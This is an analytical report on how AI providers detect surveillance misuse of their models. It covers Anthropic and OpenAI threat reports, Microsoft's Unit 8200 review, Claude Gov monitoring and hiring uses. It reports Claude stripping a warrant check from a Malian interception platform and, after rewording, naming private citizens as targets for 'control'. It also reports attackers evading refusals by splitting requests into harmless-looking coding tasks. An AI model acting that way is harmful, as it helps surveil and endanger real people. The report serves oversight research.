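In June 2026, Anthropic banned the account of a user who was building a commercial platform with Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic concluded that the work was by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user sent Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for every answer. There were six groups, including clergy, the military and the diaspora. The platform then produced briefings in formal Arabic that resembled government documents. The user also had Claude write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics.

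A market research firm might send requests much like these, with 25 posts to sort by region, age and opinion of a shampoo. The political categories make the S2T requests suspicious, and a reader could probably have seen that from a single batch. But Anthropic doesn't disclose what first drew its attention to the account. It found more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, which the customer was apparently stockpiling for later use. It lists some made-up account names that another company could search for, but doesn't think the customer had used them in an operation. It also lists hashtags that the platform tracked, and warns that they don't identify the customer.

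The other evidence comes from the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which in February 2023 described an S2T surveillance product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. According to the brochure, the product sorted posts and also used fake accounts to get into private chat groups and eventually into people's devices. Anthropic says its own findings independently corroborate the journalists' investigation. The match supports both accounts, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the customer to S2T, so it's hard to judge how independent the two accounts are.

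Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps against real targets, but the system had already sorted diaspora users by location and by whether they supported the government. Anthropic banned the account, passed indicators to partners who track surveillance vendors, and said it was working on further safeguards.

### An office that wrote files on religious leaders

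Another customer used a group of accounts to compile Chinese-language dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some of the targets were private citizens. Anthropic believes that the accounts belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, and that a single operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude translated and summarised the source material and fitted it into templates, each with a field for the target's scandals and another for "grab handles", meaning leverage that an official could exploit.

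The signals are much plainer here. The operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to use the state's own labels for Falun Gong and the Tibetan administration in exile. The targets matched the priorities of the Chinese bodies that manage religion. One user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. A historian or a diplomat might ask for a profile of a cardinal, but neither would normally need it to include a field for leverage. The operator had to explain the purpose of the dossiers to get usable ones, so the traffic contained that explanation.

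The work was already routine, with reports going out daily, when Anthropic stopped it. In its overview of the surveillance cases, Anthropic says that many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office producing "thousands of investigations per month". Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeated the figure. The case study gives no source for it, and it could be the operator's boast. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection, but it doesn't report how long the office had been using Claude or what happened to the people in the files.

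### A consultant who built an interception platform

In Mali, one subscriber used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the state intelligence service. The subscriber designed the platform to collect calls, messages and call records from all three of the country's mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. An intelligence officer could then request a dossier on any phone number.

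Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers, so the check was off by default.

Anthropic says that Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers, and that the platform ran entirely on local models on the customer's premises. One sentence in the case study could instead mean that Claude wrote the dossiers itself. If the platform did use only local models, Anthropic may never have received any Malian's phone records.

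Anthropic discloses fewer signals for this case than for the other two. It describes the platform's features, but not what led it to the account or any technical indicators that another company could search for. The request about the warrant seems to be the most informative signal, because much of the code for a lawful system would look the same. Many countries require phone companies to be able to intercept calls when a court orders it.

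The customer had already deployed the platform when Anthropic banned the account, so the ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work but left the platform running. Anthropic also added new detections. Anthropic cites reports by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures. Those reports explain why the platform is dangerous, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used it against a particular person.

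### Analysing people and writing the software that does

The S2T customer and the religious-affairs office had to send Claude material about people every time they wanted an answer, so Anthropic had many chances to notice, and closing the accounts interrupted the work. The Malian consultant needed Claude only while writing the program. Engineers can test such a program on invented names and numbers, so the traffic may contain no personal data, and the traffic stops when the program is finished.

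Suppose the parcel company's security office wants to know which drivers are organising a union. If it pastes their messages into the model, the provider receives the names, the messages and the question. But the office could ask the model to write a program that searches messages for certain topics, then run that program with a small open-weight model on its own computer. The provider would see a developer working on a text search, perhaps with three made-up messages as test data, and a classifier trained to detect people's private details would find none.

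The Iranian cases suggest that models, too, are worse at detecting surveillance when users request it as a programming task. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and build an interface for a case-management system that held files on individuals. The other used Claude to build tools for identifying people online. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

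Another Iranian customer was developing malicious software to use against people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It did worse when the customer split the project into small web development tasks that each looked harmless. These aren't controlled comparisons, since the requests differed in more than form. Anthropic also gives no refusal rate for the surveillance software.

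Claude didn't reliably refuse requests to analyse people. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese police academy asked it for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. Because a model may comply with some requests, its provider can't measure attempted surveillance by counting refusals.

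### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. Its surveillance cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve users in China, and in most of them the user wanted help with paperwork related to a surveillance system. The relevant reports are *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026).

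| Report | What users asked for | Signals disclosed | How far the work had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sales descriptions and corrected code for a tool that watches social media for protests abroad | Prompts in Chinese during mainland office hours; volume and variety typical of manual use | Unknown; the code mostly named a Llama model from Meta |
| October 2025 | Plans for a social media "probe"; a proposal to match travel bookings with police records and give warning of Uyghurs' movements | The purposes and government clients that users described | Plans and proposals; OpenAI couldn't confirm any use |
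| February 2026 | Edits to status reports on operations against dissidents and foreign politicians | The contents of the reports, which OpenAI matched to public posts | Under way, partly with locally run Chinese models |
| June 2026 | A concept for a system to monitor "key persons" online | Vocabulary typical of China's public security system | A general answer of about 500 words on storing data |

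These users revealed their purpose for much the same reason as the religious-affairs office did. A sales pitch or project proposal has to explain what the product is for, but it is weak evidence that the product works or even exists, because vendors exaggerate. The documents from February 2025 included claims that the tool's findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, and OpenAI couldn't verify them. In the June 2026 case, OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users belonged to.

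The February 2026 case has better outside support. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report included a hashtag, which OpenAI found on several platforms from late October onwards, usually on posts that almost nobody had seen. Outsiders could also have searched for the hashtag, but they can't check most of the evidence in these reports.

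The user still had the account about two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI may not have noticed the first request, or it may have left the account open to learn more. Investigators sometimes have good reason to wait, so the time from a first suspicious request to a ban wouldn't by itself measure how well they detect misuse.

The two companies draw different conclusions about how far governments have adopted their models. In October 2025, OpenAI called its cases a "limited snapshot" that was consistent with use by individuals rather than institutions. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that states were fully integrating AI into their security bureaucracies, and cited a Chinese bureau that had written its own manual on the subject. Governments may have expanded their use of AI in the eleven months between the reports. Anthropic's customers also used its coding agent, which is better suited than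 a chat window to producing automated daily reports. But each company chose which cases to publish, and a few striking cases can't show how common a practice is.

OpenAI's more recent cases may have less bearing on surveillance. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns from OpenAI's October 2026 report, both of which spread propaganda.

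### Tips from other companies

Some investigations begin outside the company that makes the model. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Anthropic looked for related activity on its own service and found an account producing political tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. It removed the account and the organisation behind it.

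Anthropic might have had trouble finding that account on its own, because the same person used the same template, word for word, to promote Kenyan shops. Writing fifty cheerful tweets about a shop is much the same task as writing fifty about an electricity tariff, but only the tariff tweets were part of a covert political campaign.

Social media companies can see how a model's output is used outside the chat window. Acting on a lead from Meta, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that may have been connected to a scam in Cambodia. In another case, OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which concluded that the activity seemed to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. Published reports can also provide leads. After reading about an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025, OpenAI linked the operation to someone it had banned the year before.

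These tips concerned scams and propaganda, which leave more public traces than surveillance does. A social media company might notice somebody collecting posts in bulk, but it wouldn't see the dossiers. Neither company says that a tip led to any of the surveillance cases described here, although Anthropic doesn't disclose how its three began. A tip about the parcel company is even less likely, because other technology companies have little reason to look for an employer that ranks warehouse applicants.

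### What the published numbers leave out

Anthropic writes that the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They are good evidence that particular uses have occurred, since Anthropic had access to the customers' requests, but they can't be used to estimate how many customers use Claude for surveillance.

The choice of cases also reflects where investigators look. OpenAI presents its work on surveillance as a defence against authoritarian governments, and the relevant part of its October 2025 report is explicitly about China. OpenAI doesn't allow use from China, and Anthropic banned the Iranian units partly for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so an investigator who finds such a customer has grounds for a ban before proving anything about surveillance. The investigator would have no such grounds against a European police contractor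 with an ordinary business account, so the lack of similar cases from Europe is only weak evidence that there are none.

Anthropic publishes totals separately from its case studies. The counts below come from Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025 and Anthropic (2026) for the second half. The percentages are based on these rounded counts.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
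| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

The last row doesn't establish a false alarm rate of about one in a thousand, because there were only 52,000 appeals against 1.45 million bans in the second half of the year, and some of those appeals may have concerned earlier bans. People who ran disposable accounts had little reason to appeal, and neither did innocent customers who could open an account with another provider. Calculating the precision of the flags would also require the number of customers whom a classifier flagged and an employee then cleared, which the figures omit.

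Anthropic's ban totals don't show how many bans were for surveillance, because they combine breaches of the usage policy with breaches of other terms, including use from unsupported countries. Anthropic does give a figure for child safety (5,005 pieces of content reported in the second half of 2025), so it can evidently count at least one kind of violation separately.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people or organisations behind them. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic banned all of those in one half-year, this one company's accounts would outnumber those in all of Anthropic's published surveillance cases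 many times over.

Other publications fill only some of the gaps. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that its classifiers are Claude models, each instructed or trained to detect a particular kind of violation, and that several can monitor a conversation at once. But its figures cover only certain features of Claude.ai, so they exclude the API that the parcel company uses. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds, from scams to hacking, in about 20 months. That count includes only published disruptions, so it leaves out suspicions that came to nothing.

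The closest thing to a dataset covers hacking rather than surveillance. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and found that 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic scored each account on the threat the customer posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Similar data on surveillance would let outsiders compare customers who analysed people with customers who built surveillance tools. It would cover only accounts that Anthropic had caught, so it wouldn't show what Anthropic had missed.

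None of the surveillance case studies gives both the date when the misuse began and the date when investigators noticed it. The closest substitutes are descriptions of how far each project had progressed, "pilot stage" for S2T and "deployed" for Mali. These at least show whether a ban came in time, which may matter more to the people under surveillance than how many days detection took. A ban may also only move the work elsewhere. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that some customers had switched to open-source models once the company's safeguards or enforcement made Claude too troublesome to use.

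Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published cases include an ordinary business that broke the conditions on a high-risk use. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of harm, including fraud, weapons and the copying of its models, but not employment decisions or medical care. The customer linked to S2T was a business, but it broke an outright ban, not a condition. The only hiring case in these reports involves fake applicants. In February 2025, OpenAI described people, possibly connected to North Korea, who used ChatGPT to invent job applicants and answer interview questions. A team that looks for spies and criminals would not have been interested in an employer that used the same model to reject real applicants without anyone reading their applications.

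## How is a use discovered when the provider cannot read the content?

The investigators behind the published surveillance cases could read what their customers had typed. Often a provider can't, because the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, buys access through an intermediary, runs the model on a closed network or has downloaded an open-weight model. Such uses can still be discovered. In two disputes, one over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud and the other over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, the public learned of the contested use from journalists.

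### Four blind spots

| Arrangement | What the provider can't see | What it still has | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The text of past requests and answers | Account details, bills, volume, timing and perhaps the results of automatic checks | The customer |
| Sale through an intermediary | Usually the requests, and sometimes who the customer is | Its contract with the intermediary and total sales | The intermediary and the customer |
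| Closed network | Anything that happens on the network | The contract, deliveries of new versions, feedback and complaints | The customer and its contractors |
| Open-weight model | Who runs the model and what for | Download counts and public mentions | The user |

A provider that keeps no requests under a zero-data-retention agreement still has to count them for billing, so it would notice the parcel company's burst of 1,400. If the contract allows it, the provider could also keep the results of automatic checks and discard the text. An investigator might then have 1,400 flags for "evaluates a job applicant" but, without even one template to read, couldn't tell whether they came from an employer or from a charity that helps people with their CVs.

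When a customer buys through an intermediary, the requests may still exist, but another company has them. If the parcel company used an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it would be up to Microsoft, not OpenAI, to notice the ranking. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its terms require customers to have human oversight and access controls for AI, and prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Detection is harder with more intermediaries. If the parcel company rented recruitment software from a firm that rented the model from Microsoft, Microsoft might see only one account, with the requests of 300 employers mixed together.

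On a closed network, the customer runs the model on computers that the provider can't reach. The provider delivers the model and may hear about problems with it, but the customer's requests never leave the network.

The developer of an open-weight model may not know that someone is using it. Sometimes a different company finds the evidence. OpenAI found a Llama model named in the code of a surveillance tool, which suggested how someone might be using Meta's model. Meta presumably had no evidence of this use. If the parcel company ranked applicants with a downloaded model on its own computer, and never asked another AI service for help, the only evidence would be inside the company, in the program, a spreadsheet of scores and the staff who used them.

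### How Microsoft investigated the Israeli military

The Israeli case mainly concerned cloud storage, but it also involved some AI services. It is relevant here because Microsoft investigated a customer and cut off part of its service without opening any of the customer's files.

The Associated Press had reported, according to Fortune, that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. After employees complained, Microsoft began its first investigation, carrying out an internal review and hiring an outside firm, which it didn't name. The investigators interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

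On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Israeli site Local Call published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, an intelligence unit roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency, moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

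The reporters needed both the leaked Microsoft documents and their 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents included amounts, places and dates, but apparently didn't state the project's purpose beyond deepening the partnership. The summaries of a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, didn't mention Palestinians. An auditor with only those files would have learned about a very large and sensitive storage project for an intelligence agency, but would have needed the intelligence officers to explain whose calls were in it.

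The volume of data was suggestive but ambiguous. According to the documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, which the article equates to roughly 200 million hours of audio. That conversion implies 57.5 megabytes an hour, or about 128 kilobits a second, and assumes that every file was a recording. Phone calls can take much less space, so the same storage could hold far more hours of calls, or fewer if much of it contained something else. +972 also notes that dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and that nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

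Microsoft's employees may have had enough information to guess what the unit was storing. The unit told the company that it planned to move up to 70% of its data, including top-secret material, to Azure, and their engineers were in touch daily. One intelligence source said the unit didn't formally tell Microsoft's Israeli executives what the files were. But the source added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" once you hear that the files are audio and the servers are full. Microsoft said it had never known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

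The Israeli military's reply was less believable. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft found evidence that the defence ministry had been using Microsoft's storage in the Netherlands. A provider would probably have learned very little by simply asking this customer.

### What Microsoft found in its own records

Microsoft announced a second review on August 15 and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consultancy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. On September 25, Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's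 reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions.

The second review took less than six weeks to find what the first had missed, partly because the two differed in scope. The first looked for evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, while the second examined one unit's storage of intercepted calls. The reporters had also told Microsoft where to look. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

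Microsoft acted without proof that the files were phone calls, since a bill for storage in the Netherlands doesn't show what is stored. It reviewed the decision with the ministry and gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that the use complied with the terms of service. This seems a reasonable way to handle a customer whose files the provider can't read, because when business records and outside reports suggest the same use, the customer is best placed to provide an innocent explanation. This approach would be harsher on a small company that couldn't spare the staff to answer.

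The decision may not have reduced the surveillance much. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli military officials who said that the unit had expected the decision, had backed up the data beforehand and had lost no operational capability. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, so Microsoft evidently knew no more than the public about the data's location once the customer left.

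Berger also asks where a provider should stop objecting. If Microsoft objects to a surveillance programme that stores its recordings on Azure, it could also object when analysts write up the results in Word. The same difficulty applies to a language model, which might both translate an intercepted call and format a lunch menu.

### What remained unanswered

Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and four other organisations wrote to the company on May 7 asking it to release its findings. Covington finished its work after the September announcement, and its factual findings didn't change. Microsoft promised five improvements, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances abroad. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human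 rights governance after review* (2026) treats the inquiry as closed.

The summary leaves out most of what an outsider would want to know. Microsoft doesn't name the AI services it disabled or explain what the unit did with them, so it's unclear whether a model transcribed the calls, translated them or picked out callers. Microsoft also doesn't say which parts of the Guardian's reporting it couldn't support, or whether employees knew what the files were. According to press reports that EFF cites, Microsoft fired the head of its Israeli business shortly after the May letter. EFF complained that the public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason.

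Microsoft employees may normally open requests that the company's abuse-monitoring software has flagged, but Microsoft says that neither it nor its lawyers looked at the ministry's content during the Israeli investigation. Microsoft doesn't explain whether its abuse monitoring covered the ministry's AI services. If it did, either the software flagged nothing or nobody followed up on the flags. Otherwise, a customer with some of the most sensitive uses had less monitoring than an ordinary business.

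Business records would be much less helpful for finding most undeclared uses of a language model. The Israeli project took up thousands of terabytes, needed a dedicated team of engineers and, by Microsoft's estimate in 2023, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A project that large generates many invoices and emails. At the rate Anthropic paid to run Clio, processing 1,400 job applications would cost about 70 cents. Long applications might cost ten times as much, but Microsoft's accountants would not notice an extra seven dollars on the parcel company's bill.

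### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic supplies the US military with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The most reliable description of what the company can see of the military's use is a 2026 court ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it on August 27 in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

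Claude Gov has a weaker monitor than the commercial version of Claude. The monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't change the model or switch it off, and can only train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it, and Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests.

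The government's case for the designation originally relied on Anthropic being able to tamper with a deployed model, which would require more access than Anthropic describes. The government runs the networks, so it was well placed to prove Anthropic wrong, but it offered no evidence and eventually backed away from the argument. That makes Anthropic's account considerably more credible than a company's description of itself usually is.

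Anthropic still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If an agency breached the policy by doing this with Claude Gov, the monitor might record a series of high risk scores, but Anthropic wouldn't find out unless somebody with access to the network told it.

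Customers sometimes reveal what they are doing when a model doesn't work for them. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. A refusal can therefore lead a customer to explain its purpose, at least if it has nothing to hide. Customers have no such reason to get in touch if the model complies with every request.

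### The question about an operation

In early 2026, news organisations reported that the US military had used Claude in its January operation in Venezuela. Some accounts said someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir, a military software contractor, about this. The content and tone of the question are disputed.

The court record contains a similar story. In a memo of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, complained that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later said he was referring to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a vendor of operational support software. The order doesn't name the vendor or the operation, so the link to Palantir and Venezuela depends on the press accounts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the administrative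 record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use was wrong or had some other concern. Michael didn't identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides agree that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it, and he said publicly on February 26 that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

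If the executive was asking whether the military had used Claude, Anthropic probably couldn't tell from its own records. If the executive was commenting on a known use, somebody must have told Anthropic about it. Either way, the information would have come from people, because the company couldn't read the prompts.

### How much could Anthropic see?

NBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had high visibility into how the military used Claude. But in a brief to a federal appeals court in April 2026, Anthropic said that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no way to shut it down, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

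These statements can't both be true if they are about reading prompts on the same classified system, but they can plausibly be reconciled in two ways. NBC's sources may have been describing other systems. Some government agencies, including the disease control agency, used the commercial model, where Anthropic's ordinary safeguards could detect harmful activity. Or the sources may have meant knowledge gained without reading prompts. Anthropic negotiated the permitted uses, worked through partners and received requests from the Pentagon, so its staff could have known a good deal about what the military wanted Claude for. The court found that Anthropic lacked "direct visibility", which is compatible with this kind of indirect knowledge.

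Someone who wants to reassure the public that the military is following Anthropic's rules has a motive to exaggerate how much the company sees. Anthropic had the opposite motive in court, because the government was accusing it of having too much control. But the government could check the facts in Anthropic's brief and didn't refute them, so the brief is much better evidence about prompts on classified networks. NBC's sources might still be right about what Anthropic's staff heard from partners and officials.

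A June remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, fits this reading. The Next Web reported that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed children at a school in Minab, Iran. He said that a human makes the final decision. If Anthropic could have looked up how the military used Claude, he could have given a more definite answer, although secrecy rules might have stopped him.

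### When the provider asks

On a closed network, asking the customer is one of the few ways a provider can learn about a use. The Pentagon's reaction shows that asking can count against the provider. Michael's memo listed the executive's comment among the reasons why Anthropic had become a greater risk. He also said that Anthropic had proposed, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon be required to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's two prohibitions. Such a call would have declared the use to the provider in advance. Michael objected that this would give Anthropic "an approval role in the operational decision chain", though the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy.

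Two courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's response. Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel supply-chain risk designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1 and Lin's ruling remained in effect. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law.

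On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. If the September decision stands, other providers may become more cautious about restricting what a government does with their models, and perhaps about asking how it uses them.

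### What outside discovery depends on

A use leaks only if someone who knows about it objects enough to talk. The Israeli project involved intelligence officers, Microsoft engineers and officials at two ministries, and some people in the unit were uneasy about keeping sensitive material abroad. At the parcel company, one developer and a few people in the personnel department know about the ranking, and they may see nothing worth reporting.

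Microsoft has since given its employees a way to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. This could have prompted reports from the engineers who discussed audio files with Unit 8200, but not from the intelligence officers, who knew much more about the purpose and worked for the customer. Reporters could talk to both groups and compare what they heard with the documents. They had been working on the subject for some time and had published an investigation into the Israeli army's cloud purchases earlier in 2025. Few newsrooms would spend that long on a more ordinary case, such as how a parcel company fills warehouse jobs.

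What happens after publication depends largely on the contract. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could disable the services without first proving that Unit 8200 had broken any law. It was also under pressure from employees, and 60 investors had asked it in July to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI. Anthropic could also have objected under its contract if the Pentagon broke one of the company's two prohibitions, but it couldn't switch off a model it had handed over. Its practical options would have been to complain, go to court or decline to supply the next version.

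Lawsuits can reveal facts that a company wouldn't publish. Without them, outsiders might never have learned that Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic can't read. But those facts emerged because the two sides were arguing about whether Anthropic was a security risk. Neither lawsuit was about whether the military had used Claude in a prohibited way, so the judges didn't need to find out.

In principle, a court could also order a cloud company to hand over files that the company has promised its customer not to open. In 2022, according to documents that +972 describes, Israel's Justice Ministry feared that lawsuits abroad might force cloud companies to give up the data. The ministry noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and warned that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Unit 8200 went ahead with the project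 despite these concerns.

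## Can undeclared use in hiring be detected?

Many employers tell pollsters that they use AI to screen job applicants. Pollsters rarely ask whether the AI is a general-purpose model or software made for hiring, and the best-known disclosure law and lawsuit have mainly revealed the use of hiring software. If an employer ranks applicants through an ordinary chatbot or API account, outsiders will probably find out only if someone at the company reveals it or a regulator examines how its recruiters work.

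### What employers tell pollsters

In June 2026, Resume Genius, which sells résumé-building software, surveyed US hiring managers and members of hiring teams through the polling platform Pollfish. *AI impact on hiring 2026* (2026) reports that 58% used AI to screen résumés and applications, and 44% used it to match candidates with jobs. The company gives the number of respondents as 1,500 in one place and its target as 1,000 in another. HR Dive reports a similar figure, 67%, from a survey of more than 1,000 US recruitment and human-resources leaders.

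The figures on rejection are much less consistent. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 65% said AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review, and 14% said it rejects more than half of them. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026) describes another Resume Genius survey, which found that only 6% let AI advance or reject candidates with limited human review. A further 19% said AI screened out some candidates under rules that people had set, bringing the total to 25%.

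The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. A manager whose software discards everyone without a work permit could truthfully say both that it rejects people automatically and that humans are in charge of the rules. But the gap is too large for either figure to be a reliable estimate of how often a model rejects people on its own.

None of these figures separates ChatGPT or an API from dedicated hiring software. The closest evidence on general chatbots is a survey by the career site Resumebuilder.com, which CBS News' *AI could determine whether you get hired or fired* describes as covering managers who use "tools like ChatGPT". The survey mostly concerns existing employees. Brenner's *Survey of managers highlights the widespread use and potential risks* reports that about 60% of the 1,342 managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, including raises and dismissals,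 and 20% admitted to letting AI decide without human input.

Brenner, an employment lawyer, suspects that managers use AI for such decisions more than their employers realise. If so, a survey of personnel directors would undercount this use, and an employer could honestly deny a use that one of its managers had started on a personal account. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of generative AI in recruiting, includes the questions a better survey would need: which model a recruiter uses, whether the company has customised it, whether the account is personal or business, and what the recruiter does with the output.

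Nobody has a good estimate of how many employers rank applicants with a general-purpose model. Anthropic's figure for recruitment data in its API traffic isn't one, because it counts transcripts, not employers.

### What employers tell a regulator

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily described their recruitment to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many of them were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem may well be worse among other employers.

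Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same ICO report, describes a manager who receives each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review every score, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject the candidates.

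An investigator who read only the training manual would have concluded that this employer was reviewing every applicant. The ICO's example also means that the same recruiter can make a properly reviewed decision about one applicant and an automated decision about the next.

The same chapter describes an undeclared use of dedicated hiring software. The ICO had previously noted that many developers didn't design or market their scoring tools for making decisions. Its conversations with employers suggest that some use the tools to make decisions anyway. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 UK personnel and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

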